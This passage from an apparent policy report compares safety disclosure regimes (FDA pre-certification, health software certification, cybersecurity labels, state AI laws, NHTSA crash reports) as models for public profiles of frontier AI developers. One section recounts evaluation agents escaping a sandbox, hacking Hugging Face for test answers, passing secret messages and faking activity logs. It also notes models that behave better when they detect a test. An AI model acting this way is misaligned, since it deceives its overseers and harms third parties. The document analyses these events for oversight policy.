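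A new law could remove most of those obstacles, but the pilot also showed a limit to judging products by their developer. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace checks of a product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. A well-run company can still make a product that gives wrong diagnoses. Frontier AI models are novel almost by definition, so the same limit probably applies to them.

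The pilot also tested how much of an appraisal to pass on to the FDA's product reviewers. A bare statement that the company had passed and a detailed report were both workable. Medium-length summaries worked worst because they "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who, like readers of a public profile, had not seen an appraisal.

The public never learned how any of the nine companies had performed, because much of the information they provided was confidential. The pilot also did not establish whether companies with better appraisals made safer products. Every product submitted during the pilot still went through the ordinary review.

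### The public list of certified health software

The closest existing model for an AI developer's profile may be the Certified Health IT Product List, a US government website on medical records software. In 2009, Congress created payments for doctors and hospitals that adopted certified software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program. Approved laboratories test each product, and private bodies then certify it and follow up on complaints.

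According to ONC's *CHPL Public User Guide*, dated May 2022, each entry in the list covers one version of one product and has its own code. The code for Sunrise Ambulatory Care, a product for clinics, is 15.04.04.2891.Sunr.AM.02.1.170929.

| Part of the code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 15 | Certified under the 2015 edition of the rules |
| 04 | The laboratory that tested it |
| 04 | The body that certified it |
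| 2891 | The developer |
| Sunr | The product |
| AM | The version |
| 02 | The second listing of this product to inherit an earlier version's certification |
| 1 | Needs additional software to meet the requirements |
| 170929 | Certified on September 29, 2017 |

The entry also shows which requirements the version met and which test tools the laboratory used. For functions that affect patient safety, the developer must report how it tested the software with users, including how many people took part, how long each task took and how many errors they made.

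A separate tab shows what happened after certification. A certification body that finds a product breaking the rules must update the entry at least weekly. The entry then details the finding and gives the developer's explanation of why it agrees or disagrees, the deadline for a fix and the date of the fix. If the body checked the product at randomly chosen customers, the entry also gives the number of sites checked and how many passed.

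Each developer has a page that lists all its products, including those that have lost their certification, with the number of failures recorded for each. Another page lists developers banned from certifying anything, including upgrades to current products. ONC can impose this ban if a developer withdraws a product under investigation, or even if it withdraws one after receiving notice of an inspection. This makes it hard for developers to escape a bad finding by withdrawing the product first. A similar rule could apply to AI developers that retire a model during an inquiry.

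ONC (2016) issued a rule that expanded public access to the results of these checks. Healthcare Dive reported on a published list of failures that included well-known products such as Practice Fusion and Allscripts FollowMyHealth.

ONC's *DYK*, a blog post from February 2022, counted 993 failures to conform since 2016. Only two products still had any open. ONC says developers resolve many failures quickly, which may explain why so few remained open. But the total combines minor lapses with dangerous faults and isn't adjusted for how many people use each product, so readers can't use it to compare developers. The website lists the number of known users for products that have lost their certification, and would be more useful if it did so for every product.

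A clean entry is weak evidence too. ONC's *Upgrading the Certified Health IT Product List* warns that a product may not have been checked recently, and that random checks cover only some products each year. By May 2022, the user guide said that certification bodies "may also elect" to do random checks. The program therefore relies heavily on complaints. SLI Compliance, one of the certification bodies, says in its *ONC ACB 2026 Surveillance Plan* (2026) that it accepts anonymous complaints and that developers must hand over customer lists and complaint logs on request. An authority investigating an AI developer would need similar powers to find customers who had seen a failure and not reported it.

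The health list will soon contain less information because a rule published on October 28, 2026 removes 14 of the 60 requirements for certification. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that developers will no longer have to submit plans for testing their products in real use, though ONC is still issuing notices to developers that break the remaining rules. Developers will also no longer have to disclose background information about software that makes predictions to guide care, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* justifies the changes as a way to cut developers' costs. From 2027, a product could have a cleaner record than its predecessor because fewer rules applied to it. An AI profile should therefore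 show which edition of the rules applied to each entry, as the health list does.

### Sixteen drug codes

In the health software program, the US government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, cheated on a certification test. To pass, a product had to retrieve standardized drug codes from a complete database. The company allegedly typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software instead. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the software also sometimes failed to check reliably for dangerous drug interactions. The company settled in 2017, and no court decided whether it was liable.

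Apathy, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US*, found six vendors that had settled with the Justice Department for a total of $379.8 million. Four were accused of misrepresenting their software to get it certified, three of them by writing the test's answers into the product. At least 76,831 clinicians used the six vendors' products during the years in question.

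Apathy and colleagues recommend keeping the specific tests secret from vendors and checking products more often after certification. Both changes would suit AI models, since training a model on a known test is much like typing in the 16 codes. But secret tests would not stop a model from behaving better when it detects that it is being tested, so authorities would also need evidence from ordinary use.

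Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, sued eClinicalWorks on the government's behalf over its false certification and received about $30 million of the settlement. He could sue because the certification had led the government to pay incentives to doctors and hospitals that used the software. If federal agencies required an accurate safety profile before buying an AI system, a developer that falsified its profile might face similar lawsuits. The chance of a large reward would encourage people to look for errors, but only in records that affected whether the government paid.

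### Scores from outside and labels from inside

Commercial cybersecurity ratings require no cooperation from the company being rated. BitSight, SecurityScorecard and their competitors scan the parts of a company's network that face the internet. They look for outdated software, badly configured servers and signs that criminals control some of its machines. BitSight gives a number like a consumer credit score, while SecurityScorecard gives a letter from A to F. Insurers and large customers pay for the detailed results.

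*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether external scans of organizations' networks can predict security incidents. It combined 258 external measurements with more than 1,000 incident reports. The resulting statistical model flagged 90% of the organizations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 companies had a breach next year, the model would flag 27 of them and 97 of the other 970. Only 27 of the 124 flagged companies, or about 22%, would have a breach. As with the trucking scores, such predictions help an insurer with many clients, but a public warning would be wrong about most of the companies it named. The incident reports also cover only breaches that became known, so the model may partly predict which companies' breaches become known.

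Raters who rely on scans can also blame the wrong company, for example by assigning it a computer that belongs to somebody else. In principles published in 2017, the US Chamber of Commerce and a group of companies asked raters to explain their methods and let companies dispute errors. Outsiders can test a public AI model much as raters scan a company's computers, but they can't test a model that the company keeps internal.

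Labels, by contrast, usually rely on information from the developer. In February 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published recommended criteria for cybersecurity labels on consumer software. It favored one simple label showing that a product met a baseline, with a link or scannable code leading to the details. The developer would state whether it followed secure development practices, which software the label covered and how long security updates would continue. NIST left it to others to run a labeling program.

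Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it displays these declarations as privacy labels without verifying them. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch and colleagues (2022) installed 1,687 iPhone apps and recorded what each one transmitted before anyone used it. At least 276 (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because an app may send much more data once someone uses it.

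Many of these errors may be honest mistakes. Tianshi Li and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iPhone app developers and found that misunderstandings were common, sometimes because developers did not know what data their apps collected through other companies' code. Heavier penalties would do little to correct errors that developers don't know about. An AI label would need precise definitions that make clear, for example, whether an agent that deletes a file and then restores it has caused an incident. Preferably, it would also come with an automatic test of each answer.

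### AI developers on a public security registry

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, keeps a public registry in which companies describe their security measures. The registry now lists several frontier developers, as the Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024), *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) and *Listings for xAI* (2026) show.

| Developer | What the entry covers | Listed since | Evidence |
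|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its programming interface and ChatGPT for businesses and universities | April 2024 | A cloud security questionnaire the company filled in |
| Anthropic | The company | October 2025 | A third-party certificate for its system of managing AI |
| xAI | Grok | January 2026 | A cloud security questionnaire the company filled in |

The entries show that frontier developers are willing to appear on a common public website, perhaps because large customers ask for security information before they buy. But a customer can hardly use the entries to compare safety. One covers a company, while the others cover products. The questionnaire covers whether the company has certain security controls, not how its models behave. Anthropic's certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that the alliance describes as demonstrating that a management system exists. In Donabedian's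 terms, that is mostly evidence of structure.

The registry handles old information well. In August 2026, its entry for OpenAI's products was marked "Deprecated" because the company had not updated a questionnaire from June 2025 in time. According to the page, this did not necessarily mean that OpenAI had broken any rule.

In October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance opened an AI section of its STAR registry, which it describes in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about AI security and can earn a badge if an automated system validates its answers. Level 2 requires an independent assessment. According to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft, Zendesk and another maker of customer service software had submitted entries by May 2026, and Microsoft and Zendesk had reached full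 Level 2. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* that in July the registry added a mark for companies whose AI agents have passed a third-party assessment.

Controls for the gravest risks are still to come. CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* describes a project to write such controls and test them in audits of real AI systems in 2027. The foundation, which grew out of the alliance, began the project in June 2026 and plans to finish it in December 2027.

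### Company, product or version

An AI profile needs all three levels, because different evidence belongs at each.

| Level | Evidence that belongs there |
|---|---|
| Company | Protection of models against theft, treatment of employees who raise concerns, whether staff follow the safety framework |
| Product | Safeguards, what the agent has permission to do, incidents, hours of use |
| Model version | Results of safety tests |

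Combining the records of a developer's products into one rate can hide a dangerous product. Suppose a developer's old model exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and its new model does so in 10 of every 1,000. If the old model still handles 90% of the tasks, the company's overall rate is 1.9 per 1,000. A customer who relied on that figure and bought the new model would see failures at more than five times the expected rate.

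If ratings covered only versions, a developer could clear its record of failures by releasing a new version. The health software list avoids this by keeping a page for each developer that links to all its past and present products.

Authorities also have to decide when a new version needs new tests. Health software can inherit an earlier version's certification if it has not changed significantly. Inheritance is riskier for AI, because a small amount of further training can change a model's behavior in ways its developer did not intend. One compromise would be to let a new version inherit the old results only if it passes a random sample of the old tests. If the new version fails 1% of tasks, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails 0.1%, the chance is only 26%, so detecting rare failures that could do serious harm would require a much larger sample.

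### Pass marks, tiers and proof

A higher level in the maturity model is supposed to mean a better organization, but in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry it mainly means better evidence. A company at Level 2 in the registry may be no safer than one at Level 1 that has not paid for an independent assessment. An AI profile that combined performance and evidence in one scale would mislead readers, so it should state separately whether a model met each requirement and who checked.

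I would start by presenting the result as a pass mark for each requirement, as NIST did with its label, with a link to the full record. This also fits the FDA's finding that a bare result or a detailed report worked better than a medium-length summary. Tiers would make sense where customers' needs differ, and each tier could have its own limit and a list of the uses that the evidence supports.

Self-declaration is enough for facts that outsiders can easily verify, such as which versions are on sale or what a published policy promises. Claims about how a model behaves need an independent test with questions the developer has not seen, followed by checks in ordinary use. Because there are so few frontier developers, an authority could test every major version and require random checks, which the health software program leaves optional.

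## What the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 make public

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to write safety frameworks, describe new models and report serious incidents. The three states require developers to publish the frameworks and model descriptions on their own websites. Incident reports go to government offices, and the states will release only anonymized summaries.

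The state columns in the table follow three statutes: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU column combines the AI Act of 2024 with its 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

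| Record | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, on the company's website | Public, on the company's website | Public, on the company's website, from 2028 | To the AI Office within 5 working days; public summary only if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Report on a new model | Public, by the release date | Public, by the release date | Public, by the release date | To the AI Office by the release date; public summary only if needed to assess or reduce risk |
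| Risks from internal use | Confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every 3 months | Confidential, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, usually every 3 months | Confidential, to the state's emergency agency, usually every 3 months | No separate record |
| Incident report | Confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Confidential, to the new office within 72 hours | Confidential, to the emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours | Confidential, to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
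| Yearly incident summary | Anonymized, from 2027 | Anonymized, from 2028 | Anonymized, from 2029 | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028; summary and redacted copy public within 30 days | No yearly audit |
| Registration | None | Every 2 years; public list of companies | Every year; public list of companies | Within 2 weeks of reaching the threshold; public list of models |
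| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, while California can fine it at most $1 million per violation. The state fines in the table apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

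### What anyone can look up

A state framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The company must then follow its framework, but *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, points out that the law sets no particular standards for these documents. A developer can therefore break the law by doing something that would be legal for a developer that promised less.

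The rule on changes to frameworks may be more useful for a safety profile than the frameworks themselves. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A public page could then show each promise, when the company weakened it and the explanation it gave.

Reports on new models give basic facts, such as intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, so a website could collect them automatically. In all three states, companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must generally describe what they removed and why.

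Companies must publish a report on a model once they make it available to others, but a model they use only internally needs no public report, however capable it is. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made companies' risk assessments of internal use public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, companies send summaries of these assessments to the state in confidence.

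Like the lists of registered companies in New York and Illinois, China's public registry contains little about safety. Since 2024, the country's internet regulator has published the names of generative AI services that have completed compulsory registration, along with the companies behind them. Companies must submit a security assessment to register, but the registry includes neither the assessment nor any record of what went wrong later.

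### Incident reports without company names

Public-records laws normally let anyone request government documents, but all three states exempt incident reports from these laws. New York extends the exemption to reports that its new office passes to other agencies. Illinois also exempts reports from employees, auditors' notes and any unredacted audit that the state holds. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information and does not require them to publish incident reports.

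The public will have to rely on the yearly summaries, which are of little use for a profile. If a summary lists three incidents that any of seven companies could have caused, there are 84 ways to divide the incidents among the companies, from one company with all three to three companies with one each. Readers could identify a company only if the press had already covered the incident.

Even in a confidential report, a developer only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. None of the three statutes requires the company to report how long it took to notice the problem, whether it has fixed the cause, or how many hours its agents ran that year. Without the hours, the state could count a company's incidents but could not calculate a rate.

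New York could change some of this without a new law, because its office may write regulations that add reporting or publication requirements, including for what happened after an incident. The office could try to make companies publish accounts under their own names, though companies might object in court that the legislature chose to keep the original reports confidential. None of the three statutes prevents a company from publishing its own report.

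### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It must be one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
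- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behavior.

The first three categories require actual harm. If criminals stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category, even though the thieves could use the model for years. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would probably hear about mass deaths or enormous damage without a reporting law.

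Legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to industry opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They limited some incident categories to events that had caused harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another technology lobby, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

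The narrow definition makes employees more important as a source of information, but the special protections in California and Illinois cover only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

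The breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was the first prominent test of these categories. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, to a system without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to the evaluation.

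KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, outside investigators later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that some had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

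The breach didn't fit any of the three categories that require harm, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining category was deception, which has three parts.

The first is whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that this was possible, but that the agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task. The faked logs, which the investigators reported in late August, make deception much easier to argue, because developers use logs to see what their agents are doing.

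The exception for tests probably doesn't apply to OpenAI either. The statute excludes only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and it did not intend the agents to attack a real company. KQED, however, took the exception to cover the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest requirement to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Stealing test answers falls far short of that. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the breach shows that a much worse incident has become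 more likely.

California decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported. He spoke before the investigators had described the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later said SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

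State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can seek fines under SB 53, has announced an investigation.

OpenAI did notify authorities in the EU, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the event fits the EU's terms more easily than California's. But nothing requires the AI Office to publish the notification. A profile of OpenAI built only from records that these laws make public would have omitted the breach.

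### The case for confidential and narrow reporting

The California Legislature had to justify exempting incident reports from the state's public-records law. It found that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response if published. A report that a company files within 72 hours may describe a weakness it hasn't yet fixed. Early reports are also often incomplete, which is why all three states let companies amend them. A website displaying the first report of the Hugging Face breach could not have shown whose agents were responsible.

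Confidentiality may also produce more reports. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a company facing a $1 million fine and a 30% chance of discovery would report only if reporting cost it $300,000 or less. A confidential report might cost a large developer less than that in staff time and official attention. If a public report cost it $2 million in lost sales, it would not report even if discovery were certain, because the fine would be smaller than the loss.

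A company that hides an incident risks a bad reaction from customers as well as a fine. Still, a state that wanted to publish incident reports by company would be wise to raise its fines first. The EU's maximum fines are large enough to support publication, but the American ones were set for a system in which reporting does a company little harm.

Narrow reporting has practical advantages too. A small state office might overlook serious errors if it received every agent error from every developer. A company's staff may also be too busy containing an incident to write a detailed report, so Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the incident is over.

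These are good reasons to delay publication and withhold technical details, but weaker reasons never to name the company. Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the breach publicly in July, and Arnold and Llerena found the outside experts who then discussed it invaluable for understanding what had happened. As KQED notes, California already makes hacked companies disclose data breaches. The attorney general posts notices of the larger ones online under each company's name. An AI developer whose agents steal a company's customer data does not have to disclose the theft publicly, though the hacked company may have to.

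### What Illinois will require from 2028

The audits required by a new Illinois law will be the first compulsory public evidence of whether frontier developers keep their promises. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

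The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor must also have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but developers will still choose and pay their auditors, as plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The law includes none of the changes that made auditors there more honest.

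The Illinois General Assembly specified what the audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material failures to comply, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority
- the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kinds of information examined
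- the lead auditor's signature

With the list, a profile could go beyond a pass or fail and show whether the auditor interviewed staff or only read documents, and whether the same failure appeared two years in a row.

The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements, but the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section. Read literally, the law therefore doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident, although the auditor would have to check whether the developer followed its own procedures for handling them. A developer could receive a favorable audit even if it had failed to report an incident.

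The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict notes and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the same redacted copy to the state. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact it, so officials may be unable to tell whether it removed genuine secrets or embarrassing findings. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the first reports might not appear until 2029.

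### Proposals for better reporting

Since the breach, most reformers have wanted companies to report incidents before anyone is hurt. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and any event that reveals unexpected abilities or a security failure. They want regulators to be able to adjust the list as the technology changes.

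Although its leaders opposed SB 1047, OpenAI also asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face breach. But in the quoted passage OpenAI asks for monitoring and better security, and a company could do both without telling the public anything.

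More incident reports would help little if they remained so short. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about a breach, including how the company detected it, how long that took, whether similar incidents had happened before and whether the harm is continuing. These answers would also be useful in a profile, since a developer that stops an intrusion within an hour is probably safer than one that takes a month. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have investigative powers to get these answers, because companies that volunteer details now face more scrutiny than companies that stay silent.

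GovAI would go further and require an independent investigation of every sufficiently serious incident or near miss. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, but it set the limits of what they could examine. GovAI also recommends that developers preserve specified data, that agents be easier to trace to whoever is responsible for them, and that regulators check whether companies have made the repairs they planned. It suggests a trial of safe harbors to encourage early reports.

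Most of this information would go to governments and other developers. None of GovAI's seven recommendations is to publish incident reports by company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It presents SB 53 as a first step that relies on companies to manage their own risks and on public bodies to check their claims. Arnold and Llerena come closest to supporting a public profile, since they would let governments share information with the public where appropriate.

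It may be right to start with confidential reports and publish later. An authority needs good reports before it can publish anything useful, and companies will probably report more frankly at first if they know their reports are confidential. But the proposals would leave customers and voters about as poorly informed as they are now unless a later law set a date for publication.

California is already revising its rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18, 2026, to develop new AI safety regulations. The order revives parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (LAist, 2026). He also signed two laws on auditing that month. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according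 to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A profile could link each audit to the auditor's entry in that registry.

### The possibility of a federal law

Congress could override the state laws, and President Trump has opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and New York still opened its registration portal in November 2026. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that in late September, Trump announced a voluntary accord under which technology companies would police themselves. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this preference for self-regulation with California's new laws.

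All three states would let developers report incidents under a future federal system instead of to the state, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. In New York, a developer that uses this option must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California could stop receiving reports. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, but doesn't require the audit results to be public.

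## Incident reports on automated cars, medical devices and AI systems

US regulators already publish incident reports on cars and medical devices, but the new AI laws keep reports of AI incidents confidential. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. It posts the reports online every month under each company's name.

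### Crash reports that name the company

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on June 29, 2021, to 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and developers of AI and other software, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems and partial automation. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. Partial automation controls speed and steering, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if either was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

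The table, based on NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), compares the rules before and after the latest amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025.

| Event | Earlier rule | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within 1 day | Report within 5 days |
| Airbag deployed or vehicle towed | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days, but towing counts only for automated driving |
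| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Report every one, monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something |
| A month without crashes | Report that there were none | No report |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Ending the monthly reports of no crashes also saved work, but a public profile would be weaker without such reports, which came close to the assurance of full disclosure that Milgrom's theory requires. A handful of AI developers could sign a similar statement every month with almost no effort, and a false one would give a regulator clear grounds for a penalty.

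NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order in its current form. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it rejected proposals to add near misses, total mileage and independent verification. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

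Anyone can download the reports. Each gives the company, vehicle model, month, road conditions, what the vehicle hit and an account of what happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency removes personal information, and that a company can ask it to withhold three items as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the account of the crash. NHTSA has told companies it will not keep the rest confidential.

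Publication has not stopped companies from reporting. NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports a year, each taking a company about two hours. A crash on a public road usually leaves a damaged car and often a witness or a police report, so a company that hides one has a good chance of being caught. AI developers are less likely to be caught hiding incidents that happen inside their own systems.

### What seventeen redacted crashes turned out to be

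For most of a year, Tesla withheld its account of every crash involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. It was the only operator of automated cars to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In 2026 it released all 17 accounts, which cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. The crashes are grouped below by what happened.

| What happened | Crashes |
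|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped | 6 |
| Another vehicle or an animal ran into the Tesla while it was moving | 3 |
| The Tesla hit a stationary object while the software was driving | 6 |
| The Tesla hit a stationary object while a remote human operator was driving | 2 |

The released accounts of the 17 crashes point to specific problems. Tesla's software sometimes failed to avoid small or awkward objects, such as a chain across a parking lot entrance, and Tesla's remote operators drove into a fence and a construction barricade. While the accounts were secret, people could blame the software for every crash or dismiss them all. Tesla had argued that releasing crash data would harm it financially, but Electrek thinks publishing the accounts from the start would have been better for the company's reputation.

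Tesla wrote these descriptions, and NHTSA publishes reports as companies submit them, though it compares them with police reports, news coverage and complaints. An AI developer's description of an incident would need a similar check, but an incident listed without a description would be nearly useless to readers. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential.

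### The most crashes and a low crash rate

Waymo has reported a larger number of serious crashes than its competitors, but it is the only one known to have a low crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, describes its study of the company in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crashes that companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then cases in which a person was driving, the car was off public roads or no real crash took place. These steps removed about a quarter of the reported crashes.

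The researchers judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo had 89 of these, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all other companies 10. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened with nobody at the wheel. Its cars drove about 50 million miles that way, so they had 1.3 such crashes per million miles. That was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same four cities, which works out to about 4 per million miles.

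Nobody can do the same calculation for Cruise or Zoox, because only Waymo publishes how far its driverless cars travel. Cruise's 50 crashes could mean a better record than Waymo's or a much worse one. The institute wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements.

In more recent figures, Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates the human rate at 3.77, after adjusting for unreported crashes and for the streets where its taxis mostly drive. The 82% difference is close to the 81% the institute found for injury crashes in the earlier data, which is some reassurance that Waymo did not choose a flattering comparison.

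A rate of 0.67 over that distance means about 180 injury crashes. Two of Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin involved injuries. A table showing only injury-crash totals would make Tesla look about 90 times safer, although the main difference may be how far each company's cars have driven.

### Companies that cannot see their own crashes

Raw counts of crashes involving partially automated cars may also be incomplete, because most of these cars are privately owned and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars automatically send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, an Engadget article relaying a Reuters report from late 2024, says that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported under the order. Bryant Walker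 Smith, a law professor, told Reuters that Tesla had more partially automated cars on the road than its competitors and collected more data from them. Both facts would raise Tesla's count even if its technology were no more dangerous.

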